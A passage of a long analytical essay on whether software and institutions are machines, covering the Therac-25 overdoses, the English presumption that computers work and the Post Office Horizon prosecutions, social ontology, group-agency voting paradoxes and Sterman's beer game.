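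In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the events that could cause it. The analysts wrote, correctly, that software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying. They also wrote that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. The tree still included the computer, but apparently only as hardware that might break, so in effect they counted only the kinds of failure that a physical device can have. They gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", and justified neither number.

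AECL's testing was also less extensive than the company made it sound. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even with no failures in that time, the formula above would give 99% confidence only that the software fails less than once every 590 hours or so.

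In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She had made this slip before, and she quickly moved the cursor back up and corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it failed to register a correction started and finished within that time. One part of the program had already set the beam for X-rays, while another moved the equipment into position for electrons. X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment because a filter absorbs so much of the beam, but that filter was not in the beam's path in the electron position.

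The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine, failed to reproduce the error and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital put the machine back into service, and three weeks after the first accident the same thing happened to a second man, who also died. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will, and they found that it depended on how fast she typed.

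A different error caused the overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine was being set up, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the equipment's position only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button on one of those passes. Testers could have found the 255th and 257th passes safe and still missed the error on the 256th.

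AECL had also looked for a broken part after an earlier accident, at Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985. It suspected a faulty switch, though it could not make the switch fail again. After redesigning that part of the machine, AECL claimed the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Leveson and Turner think a software error was probably responsible for the accident. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns in December 1985, the staff discounted an overdose partly because they believed AECL's figure.

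The Therac-20 contained the same programming error that killed people treated with the machine in Tyler, but it had not harmed any patients. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the machine sometimes blew fuses and tripped breakers three times a week when a new class arrived, then ran for months without trouble. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the fault, and the machine's protective circuits stopped the beam. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of its software. Leveson later developed this idea into a general model of accidents as failures of control.

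They also warned against blaming the software alone. AECL had no proper procedure for following up accident reports, and it told hospitals that overdoses were impossible even after hearing of earlier ones. Its later attempt to include software in the safety analysis was not much better. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company gave every software event the same failure rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is like giving the same rate to every possible car failure.

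### Nothing to look at

A mechanic who suspects an interlock is faulty can watch it move, but software gives an investigator much less to see, even when it is working normally. In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that this is part of software's nature. Land and buildings exist in space, so a map or floor plan can keep their parts in the same arrangement, but software has no shape to copy. Drawing a program takes several diagrams, including one for the order in which things happen, one for where the data goes and one for which parts depend on which. Each is useful, but they do not line up with one another, and none is a picture of the program the way a floor plan is a picture of a house.

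In *Physicality and Comprehensibility*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin gives the example of a centrifugal governor, which keeps an engine at a steady speed in a way that a child can roughly understand by watching it. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull a lever that partly closes the fuel or steam valve. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

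Software that does the same job has to read a speed sensor, ignore false signals, average the last few readings, and work out how far and how fast to move the valve. It also has to avoid reacting to every tiny change, or the engine will keep speeding up and slowing down around the right speed. None of these steps is visible. Bellovin worries that citizens and legislators can't sense what such a system is doing, and that children can't learn about it by tinkering.

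The comparison makes the governor seem a little easier to understand than it was. Some governors made engines repeatedly speed up and slow down, and nobody could tell which ones would do this by watching the balls. In 1868 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used differential equations to work out the conditions for stability. Some of the understanding people get from watching a governor may also be an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a mechanism better than they do.

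In some respects software is easier to inspect than an engine. A programmer with the source code, the text people write to make a program, can read every rule, search it for a word, stop the program at any step and look at its whole state, or try a dangerous change on a copy. But this depends on having the code and knowing how to read it. The hospitals that used the Therac-25 asked AECL for the source code, and the company refused. They also asked for a printed record of what the machine had done, to help them diagnose faults, and AECL told them the machine didn't have enough memory for this.

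### What kind of thing is software?

The Therac-25's program had no weight and could not wear out, but someone wrote it in a particular decade and hospitals had copies in particular rooms. Philosophers have disagreed about what kind of thing can have all these properties.

In 1978, James Moor argued that there is no deep difference between software and hardware. He suggested that, for a given person, software is the programs that person can change, and the rest of the computer is hardware. A program fixed in a chip may therefore be hardware to a nurse and software to the engineer who can rewrite it. That result is odd, but the definition is useful for working out who could have corrected a fault.

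Peter Suber took almost the opposite approach in 1988 and identified software with pattern itself. He first tried to exclude patterns that were only noise or had no physical form, but decided that these exclusions ruled nothing out, because some possible machine could read and run any pattern. His definition explains why copies of a program are equally good on paper, on a disk or in a chip. But it is far too broad, since it makes a strip of wallpaper software for a machine that nobody has built. The problem is close to Putnam's claim that ordinary objects realise every automaton without inputs, and it may have a similar remedy, which is to ask what some actual machine would do with the pattern.

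Timothy Colburn argued in 1999 that software is both a text that describes abstract operations and a set of electrical states that make a machine do things. He called it a "concrete abstraction" and said the two sides match because people design programming languages and computers so that one will follow the other. The term does little to explain how software can be both, but he is right that the match comes from this design work, which people can get wrong.

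Nurbay Irmak proposed in 2012 that software is an abstract artifact, like a piece of music. A symphony has no location, although its scores and performances do. Unlike a number, it began to exist when somebody composed it, and it could be lost if every score and every memory of it disappeared. Irmak's account seems to fit ordinary practice best. We say that two hospitals have the same program, which would be impossible if a program were a lump of matter, and that a company can create a program or lose it for good, which would be impossible if it were an eternal pattern. The account leaves open how much a program can change before it becomes a different one. The Therac-25, which reused routines from older machines, shows that this can matter. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that it shared code with the Therac-20.

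### Proofs and hot chips

The dispute affects what anyone can know about a program. Parnas called programs "mathematical objects", and if that is all they are, mathematicians might prove them correct and avoid half a million years of testing. In 1985 he had seen such proofs only for programs of fewer than 500 lines. In 2009 a team in Australia announced a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines. The proof shows that the code meets its specification, provided that the hardware works and the compiler correctly translates the code into machine instructions.

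The philosopher James Fetzer had argued in 1988 that conditions of this kind can never be removed entirely. A proof can establish what an abstract machine will do, because the machine is whatever its rules define, but only experience can show what a physical computer will do. Arithmetic proves that one and one make two, yet a litre of alcohol mixed with a litre of water makes slightly less than two litres. Ten computer scientists, Leveson among them, wrote an angry letter to the journal that had published his article, complaining that he had misrepresented the field's aims. Many of them already accepted that a proof concerns a model of the computer. Fetzer's point still matters for anyone who hears that a program has been "proved correct" and takes this as a promise about a machine. Parnas had pointed out that the specification itself may also be wrong. A turnstile's program can be proved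 to follow its table and still take two payments from the mother for one passage.

The conception of machines as physical objects still holds for part of every software system. Programs run on chips that can overheat, in buildings that can flood, and a stray particle can change a stored 0 to a 1. Cutting a computer's power stops every program running on it, regardless of their code. Engineers can also use a physical device to limit the harm a program can do, provided the device doesn't depend on the same program. Leveson warns in *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, that where companies still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

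By February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration had concluded that software alone could not keep the Therac-25 safe. AECL corrected the known software errors, but it also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and a sensor that showed operators the exact position of the turntable carrying the equipment. A new interlock kept the beam off if the turntable was in the wrong place, even if the software skipped its own position check, as it had on every 256th pass through the setup code.

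## What happened when the law treated computers as mechanical instruments?

English law has a version of the assumption that machines fail only through damage, in the form of a rebuttable presumption. Unless someone produces evidence to the contrary, a court presumes that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", meaning the time that matters to the case.

Judges first applied the presumption that mechanical instruments work properly to simple devices, such as a speedometer in *Nicholas v Penny* (1950) and traffic lights in *Tingle Jacobs v Kennedy* (1964). Without it, the police might have needed a mechanic to testify at every speeding trial that the speedometer worked. In 1984, *Castle v Cross* applied the presumption to an intoximeter, which measures the alcohol in a driver's breath.

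### Section 69 and its repeal

Parliament was more suspicious of computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact stated in it had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all relevant times, or that any faults had not affected the document.

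This requirement was less strict than it sounds, because a written certificate or a witness could satisfy it. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that the tills had given no trouble. She was not a computer expert, and a till could have had a programming mistake without ever giving her trouble.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacement. The presumption about mechanical instruments would then apply to computers. The Commission said it knew of no difficulties in countries without a similar rule. It also relied on the legal scholar Colin Tapper, who had written that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or caused by incorrect input data.

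The Commission foresaw that the presumption could be unfair to defendants. Once there was evidence that a computer might have been faulty, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had worked. The Commission also believed that courts would not convict people merely for failing to produce evidence of a malfunction that they were "in no position to adduce". The Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 repealed section 69, with effect from 2000.

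### Why a watch is different from an accounting system

The presumption works well for a watch. A watch repeats one motion, so if it was right at breakfast and at supper, it was almost certainly right at noon. A watch that stops usually stays stopped, and one that runs slow falls further behind, so someone who examines it later can usually tell that something was wrong. Anyone can also compare it with another watch.

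An accounting program can get one transaction in a million wrong and handle the next one correctly, even though nothing is broken. So showing that the computer was in order at the material time, in the sense that a watch is in order, doesn't show that the balance it gave was correct.

Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020), four specialists in computing and software reliability, examined both legal rules in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*. They accept that the presumption may be justified for speedometers, traffic lights and intoximeters. A laboratory can check an intoximeter's result with a blood test. Traffic lights have built-in mechanisms to stop them showing green in two conflicting directions, and independent agencies inspect these mechanisms. Large accounting systems rarely get anything like this scrutiny.

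They found that Tapper's generalisation fails for many other systems. A wrong formula in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed. In the 1990s, Intel sold many Pentium processors that made mistakes in certain calculations, and apparently nobody outside the company noticed until Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, compared results from a new computer with those from his older ones. In a Welsh case, prosecutors accused nurses of falsifying patient records because the records did not match data on a hospital computer. The trial collapsed when a technician from the system's manufacturer admitted what had caused the discrepancies.

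Even experts with full access may not find a fault. NASA specialists spent several person-years looking for a software error that could make certain Toyota cars accelerate unexpectedly, and found none. Michael Barr, an expert witness in a lawsuit against the company, later found one after about three person-years of work. Toyota disputed that the error had caused the accidents. Few defendants in criminal trials could pay for an investigation like this.

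Ladkin and colleagues thought section 69 was no better, because nobody could honestly meet its standard. Most software has between 1 and 100 defects per 1,000 lines of code, and even carefully developed safety software seldom has fewer than one. Few companies try to prove their programs correct, and the attempt may fail if the program is complex. Someone may also later change the hardware the program runs on. If courts had applied section 69 strictly, they would have had to exclude nearly every business record. When they accepted a certificate, they learned very little from it.

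The two rules put the burden of proof on different sides but relied on the same assumption about machines. Both depended on whether the computer had been working at a certain time, as though a computer could only be working or broken.

A system that is nearly always right can still be poor evidence of theft, because a company investigates only the accounts that look wrong, and these are where a rare software error is most likely to turn up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 branches and each produces monthly accounts, or 120,000 sets a year. If a software error creates a false shortfall in one set in every 10,000, and theft causes a real shortfall equally often, there will be 12 of each a year. The software is right 99.99% of the time, but half the people facing a shortfall are innocent.

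### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, recorded their sales and cash on it. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally demanded that they make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. It could prosecute in its own name, without involving the police or the Crown Prosecution Service.

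Published totals differ, probably because some count only cases brought by the Post Office and others include those brought by other prosecutors, such as the Crown Prosecution Service. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* gives more than 700 convictions obtained by the Post Office between 2000 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) refers to over 900 prosecutions, and Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals* says the government introduced legislation in 2024 to overturn around 900 convictions. The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster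 prosecutions reviews* (2026). The 2024 legislation did not cover those convictions.

One Horizon fault, found in 2015 and named after the Scottish town of Dalmellington, could make a branch appear short of money without any theft or damage. A sub-postmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 when her screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed Enter several more times. The computer received every keystroke and followed its program, which recorded another delivery each time and made her branch appear £24,000 short.

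Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, stood trial in 2010, accused of stealing £74,000. The prosecutor told the jury that if there had been a computer problem, she would have been aware of it. That argument was close to Tapper's claim that most errors are easy to notice. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In 2019, in a civil case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could create shortfalls and had done so. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. A sub-postmaster who assumed that her branch's accounts were in the terminal on her counter, where only she and her staff could change them, would have been wrong about the machine's boundary. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021, along with 38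 others.

### How much of the injustice was due to the presumption?

The government has mostly blamed people's conduct. The Ministry of Justice's press release *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and adds that changing the presumption would not stop anyone from misleading a court. The Post Office knew of errors in Horizon that a sub-postmaster could not have seen, and did not tell the people it was prosecuting. It would have had a duty to disclose those errors under any rule about computers.

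Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty to false accounting, some to avoid a theft charge, so no jury considered whether Horizon worked in their cases. The presumption that computers work properly may have influenced their lawyers' advice, but so did contracts that made sub-postmasters responsible for losses and the Post Office's insistence that the system was sound.

The earlier law did not obviously protect people either. In the 1990s, before Horizon, some Post Office branches used an accounting program called Capture. Patricia Owen, a sub-postmaster who used it, was convicted of theft in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the Capture users, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the program was wrong and ran from corrupted floppy disks. The government has agreed to compensate Capture users, but in May 2026 the Post Office was still opposing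 appeals in the Court of Appeal, including one brought on behalf of Owen, who has died. If Capture caused the shortfalls blamed on its users, section 69 failed to prevent their convictions. A certificate from Fujitsu might also have satisfied the section in the Horizon cases.

The presumption still made it easier for the Post Office to keep quiet. To make the prosecution prove that Horizon worked, a defendant first needed evidence that it might not have, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about the system and got little. The Law Commission had expected the courts to protect people in her position, but had not said how the courts would recognise them. Some jurors may also have trusted the computer more than the defendant simply because it was a computer, a tendency that psychologists call the machine heuristic.

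The Court of Appeal concluded in 2021 that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on Horizon as a definite loss and leaving the accused to show that there had been none. The presumption that a computer was working does not permit this, because the prosecution still has to prove that money is missing and that the defendant took it. The Post Office had argued for the repeal of section 69 in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, so it knew that the change would make prosecutions easier.

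### The case for keeping a presumption

Most computer evidence is routine and undisputed. Courts deal with large numbers of driving offences, and one fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. If prosecutors had to prove that every computer involved had worked correctly, defendants could delay trials by demanding proof about computers that nobody had any reason to doubt. Providing that proof would also take up the time of the few experts who could help in difficult cases.

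A narrower rule might avoid this. In January 2025, the government asked for views in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. The reform would not cover evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, reports of what is on a mobile phone, and breathalyser readouts.

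That distinction is hard to maintain, because a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor, and a phone report depends on a program finding and interpreting stored data. Ladkin and colleagues gave a better reason to treat breath tests differently when they discussed intoximeters, which is that somebody can check the result without relying on the same machine. By that standard, a bank payment that also appears in another bank's records needs less scrutiny than a shortfall that appears only in Horizon.

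Reformers have proposed several replacements for the presumption. PROBabLE Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, has proposed making prosecutors and software developers responsible for proving that a system is reliable. Some of the specialists who criticised the presumption later joined the barrister Paul Marshall and others in suggesting that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors and the results of any audits. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, so this would have given sub-postmasters specific errors to investigate. Disclosure is also more realistic than what section 69 required, because a company can hand over a list of known errors even though it can't show that there are no others. But it only works if the company is honest and somebody has noticed the errors.

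### Where reform stands

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, tried to use the Victims and Courts Bill to bring back section 69. A month later, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records, she proposed a more flexible rule. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Rules of court would have had to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge the evidence.

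Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, had met the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, and had the impression that she preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run. He complained that this would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". He also read out examples of stricter rules abroad from a letter she had sent him. In France, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany, systems must pass formal tests before anyone can rely on their output. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a result without proper access to the system that produced it, which had been the sub-postmasters' difficulty.

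Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 10 March, saying that she trusted the minister to continue the work. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 without it, so Parliament has left the presumption in place. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses. In September 2026, the ministry's web page for the call still had no summary.

### Software as a product

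The European Union has been quicker to change its product law, which had a similar difficulty with software. Its 1985 directive on liability for defective products defined a product as "all movables", roughly anything that is not land or a building. The directive specifically included electricity but did not mention software. Lawyers could argue that a program on a disk was a product because the disk was, but it was much less clear whether a download was one.

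Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps the word "movables" but expressly adds software. Its treatment of missing evidence is almost the opposite of the English presumption. If a claimant makes a plausible case for compensation, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The directive covers compensation claims, not criminal trials, and does not apply in England because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

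The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, also covers software, but as part of a machine or as a safety component. For example, a separately sold program that stops a press when someone's hand is in the way can count as a safety component. Its basic definition of machinery is still an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves.

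## Are institutions machines?

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, imagined a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge for the first time. His hosts show him colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums, laboratories and offices, and he asks where the university is. He is looking for "an extra edifice", and they have to explain that the university is just the way everything he has already seen is organised.

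The visitor makes two of the eight assumptions, location and boundary. He supposes that the university is in a particular place and has an edge, with the colleges outside it. Ryle called this a category mistake because the visitor puts the university in the same class of things as the colleges.

People who look for the extra building and don't find it may decide it is invisible. Ryle gave the example of a student of politics who understands the Home Office and the Church of England but thinks of the British Constitution as one more institution beside them. The student will tend to describe the Constitution as mysteriously hidden. Someone who takes the Average Taxpayer for a fellow citizen will think of him as "a ghost who is everywhere yet nowhere". People who talk of "the system" as a power that runs an office from behind its staff may be making the same mistake.

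Ryle's answer that a university is the way its buildings are organised would satisfy a visitor, but it doesn't explain how a university can owe money. Two universities could be organised in exactly the same way and still be separate universities with separate debts. A university can also own land and sign contracts, and it is hard to see how a way of organising buildings could do either.

### What is a company made of?

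John Searle tried to explain how things like money and borders can exist in a world of physical particles. In his 1995 book *The Construction of Social Reality*, he used the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper with green printing (X) counts as a dollar bill (Y) in a bank in Miami (C). The paper can buy things because people accept that it has a certain status, not because of its chemistry, and Searle called this kind of function a status function. He also imagined a tribe whose boundary wall decays into a line of stones. The stones can't physically stop anyone, but they still mark the border as long as the tribe and its neighbours treat them as one.

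Barry Smith, another philosopher, objected that many social things have a Y but no X. One of his examples, in an exchange with Searle that shares the book's title, *The Construction of Social Reality* (Smith and Searle, 2003), was the money in a bank account. Searle had suggested that a blip on a computer disk could count as money, but nobody can spend a blip, which only records that the money exists. Deeds likewise record ownership, and an IOU records a debt that could exist without it. Smith also described a family that acquired a painting in Amsterdam a century ago, which their descendants could prove only after a ten-year investigation. If the descendants own the painting now, the family also owned it during the 90 years when no document supported their claim.

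Searle conceded that the blips only represent money. He denied that the other cases were a problem, because he had meant the formula as a memory aid, not a definition, and because X may be needed only at the start. A promise takes a few seconds to say, but the obligation it creates continues afterwards. His own example of something without an X was a corporation. Once people have created it, he wrote, it "need have no physical realization", and it continues to exist as long as people recognise it.

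Smith imagined killing a house's owner, hiding the body and altering the records, so that everyone wrongly took him for the owner. Searle answered that when we say someone is not the real owner, we rely on other criteria that people accept for deciding who owns what. This seems right, but it means that ownership depends on people recognising general rules, and that everyone can be mistaken about a particular case. Smith (2003), in *John Searle*, still thought that the reply made difficulties for Searle's naturalism, the project of explaining institutions as an extension of biology.

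Smith (2012), in *How to Do Things with Documents*, later gave records a larger role. He developed the economist Hernando de Soto's idea that many social entities exist because paper or digital documents support them. Documents also help explain why a company can seem to have a location. English law requires every company to have a registered office where people can deliver legal papers, though nobody from the company has to work there. A company with no staff or premises can still exist in law, but it can't do anything until somebody acts for it.

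### Machines made of people

Writers who call institutions machines are usually thinking of the people who act for those institutions. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by asking why an engine that moves itself by springs and wheels, as a watch does, should not have an artificial life. He then described the state as an artificial man, with magistrates for joints, reward and punishment for nerves, and civil war for death. He had written earlier, in *De Cive*, that understanding a watch's wheels properly requires taking it apart, and that we should study the state as if it were in pieces too. This applies the assumption of inspectability to government, although Hobbes wanted readers to take the state apart only in their minds.

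The sociologist Max Weber was more interested in performance. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other organisations as a machine does with non-mechanical ways of producing goods. It is faster, more precise and more continuous, because officials follow general rules and keep files that their successors can take over. But in a 1918 passage quoted in *the machine metaphor* (McCarty, 2006), Weber called bureaucracy a "living machine". He feared that, together with the lifeless machines in factories, it was creating the conditions for a future enslavement.

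Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, argued in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that an organisation can literally be a machine. When it uses people as cogs and levers instead of as responsible human beings, he wrote, it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because anything used as an element in a machine is an element in that machine.

The historian Lewis Mumford thought that the first complex machines were made of people. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), he called them megamachines, and his main example was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids. He loosely adapted Reuleaux's definition of a machine, changing "resistant bodies" to "resistant parts", and claimed that this workforce met it in every respect. Each worker had one narrow task, and a hierarchy of officials and scribes passed down the orders. Mumford also called the megamachine invisible,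 because its parts were separate people. Archaeologists can dig up only what it built.

Wiener and Mumford show that people can be parts of a machine, like the clerk who worked the turnstile, but they don't show that every institution is a machine. Their examples depend on people giving up most of their own judgement while they work. Soldiers on a parade ground come close to doing this, unlike the members of a university department. Weber's comparison applies to more organisations but is weaker, since a bureaucracy can be as reliable as a machine without being one.

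### A court that disagrees with its judges

Even if each member of an institution behaves predictably, the institution can reach a view that is hard to predict from its members' views. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder has to pay damages. The law makes him liable only if his contract was valid and he did something the contract forbade.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he do what it forbade? | Is he liable? |
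|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions are not. Most of the judges accept each premise, and most reject the conclusion that follows from both. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later called a more general version the discursive dilemma. It needn't be very rare. Each judge can answer the two premises in four ways, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations for three judges. The dilemma arises in the six that have one judge of each kind in the table, or about 9% of them. (Real judges hear the same evidence, so the combinations are not equally likely.)

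If the court votes only on liability, the builder wins by two votes to one. If it votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from those votes, he loses, although only judge A thinks he is liable. Even someone who knew whether each judge thought the builder was liable could not predict the court's decision without knowing its procedure.

Suppose a group wants a voting procedure that works whatever consistent opinions its members hold, treats all members alike, and decides every question by the same method, using only the members' opinions on that question. Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that for connected questions like the judges', no such procedure always gives the group complete and consistent views.

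A similar conflict can develop over several months. Pettit described a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, most members may want to spend more on everything else, although no member favours an impossible budget. If the party wants to be consistent, its earlier votes limit what it can decide. Those votes work much like the state of an abstract machine, because the same ballots in September would have had a different result if the party had voted differently in March.

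In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit concluded that a group which keeps its views consistent in this way can be an agent in its own right. The group's views depend entirely on its members, but counting the members' opinions question by question won't reveal what the group's views are. List and Pettit did not mean that the group has an extra mind, like the extra building Ryle's visitor was looking for.

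The political philosopher Lars Moen disagrees. In *Eliminating Group Agency* (2023), he argues that treating a group as an agent hides how its members vote strategically. Suppose the court decides premise by premise. Judge B thinks the builder should win but sees that he is about to lose. If B votes against the contract's validity, against his real opinion, only A supports it and the builder wins. The court then officially holds that the contract was invalid, and someone who looks for the court's reasons will miss the true explanation, which is that B voted tactically.

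Moen is right that an explanation of this judgment has to mention B. It also has to mention the procedure, because B would have had no reason to lie if the court had voted directly on liability. In *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI*, Boer and Sileno (2018) point out that an organisation looks like a single actor from outside and an arrangement of roles from inside. Which description is more useful depends on what someone wants to know. The builder's bank needs to know only that the court found for him, but a lawyer preparing the next case would want to know about B.

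### What the rulebook leaves out

The main philosophical objection to calling institutions machines is that people must use judgement to apply rules. McCarty reports the sociologist Alan Scott's argument that even the most bureaucratic organisations do not really work like machines. Scott relied on the philosopher Peter Winch, who had developed Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Winch held that people acquire a rule and the ability to apply it together, but that the two are different. Officials often discuss which rule to apply in a case, and no further rule settles this.

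Suppose a clerk does the job of a turnstile, and his rulebook says to let in anyone who pays with a coin. A visitor offers a foreign coin, so the owner adds a rule that only British coins count. The next visitor has a British coin too worn to read. The owner can add another rule, but the clerk will have to interpret that one too. At some point he has to rely on training and practice to know what to do. An iron turnstile doesn't have this problem, because its slot accepts whatever fits, including a steel washer of the right size.

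This objection shows that written rules alone don't determine what an institution does. An institution could still fit Ashby's definition of a machine, since the clerk's training and habits could be part of the machine's state. But nobody could write down the habits of everyone in a tax office, so calling the office a machine in this sense would not help anyone predict its decisions.

An institution's members also have aims of their own. Adam Smith complained of the planner who thinks he can arrange people like pieces on a chessboard, forgetting that each one "has a principle of motion of its own". In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), the sociologist Peter Blau described an example from an American employment office. Managers began to rate interviewers by how many jobseekers they placed, expecting the office to carry on otherwise as before, but some interviewers started hiding vacancy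 notices from their colleagues.

Staff can also damage an institution by doing exactly what its rules require and nothing more, which is called a work-to-rule. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes Paris taxi drivers who protested by obeying every traffic regulation, which brought the centre of the city to a halt. Workers in a dispute with Caterpillar, the heavy-equipment maker, gave up the quicker methods they had worked out and went back to the procedures its engineers had specified. A turnstile already does only what its table requires, so working to rule would not change how it operates.

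A work-to-rule may exaggerate how bad the rules are, since angry employees can choose the most obstructive reading of each one. It still shows that an organisation usually depends on knowledge and goodwill that its rules don't contain. It also violates the assumption that failure comes from damage, because the organisation stops working when every member follows the rules.

### The beer game

An institution can also fail when all its members are trying to make it work. The Beer Distribution Game, a board game developed at MIT, lets people experience this. Four players run a brewery's supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, except the factory, which brews its own. Orders and deliveries take time, so beer arrives three weeks or more after a player asks for it. Each case in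 stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost as low as possible, but the players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees how much beer consumers want.

Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when they start buying eight and never change again. John Sterman of MIT analysed what the players did in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a well-known article in 1989. Of the 48 games he started with, played by 192 people including students and senior executives, he kept only the 11 games, with 44 players, that had reliable enough records. On average, the retailer's orders rose to a peak of 15 cases a week, the wholesaler's to 19, the distributor's to 27 and the factory's to 32, so an increase of four cases a week from customers became an increase of 28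 at the factory. Players ran out of beer and ordered heavily, and then had far too much.

The average team's costs came to $2,028. When Sterman had a computer play all four positions using a simple ordering rule and the best settings he could find, its costs were $204. He thought the true optimum was too complicated to calculate, so a perfect team might have done even better. The games he discarded for bad bookkeeping tended to have slightly higher costs, so the tenfold difference probably understates how badly people play.

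Most players went wrong because they forgot about beer that was already on its way. Sterman compared them to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't arrived yet. Suppose a player is 12 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. If he orders the missing 12 cases every week until some arrive, he will eventually receive 36, which is 24 too many.

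Sterman described the players' behaviour with a formula for each week's order:

order = L + α(S′ − S − βQ), or zero if this is negative.

L is the demand the player expects, S the stock in hand, S′ a target, and Q the beer ordered but not yet delivered. The number α is the fraction of the shortage that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the fraction of Q that he takes into account, from 0 if he forgets it all to 1 if he remembers everything. The average β was 0.34. On average, the formula explained 71% of the variation in a player's orders, so someone with the records could treat the brewery quite successfully as an abstract machine. But the players weren't allowed to talk to each other, which made them more like components than colleagues in a real company are.

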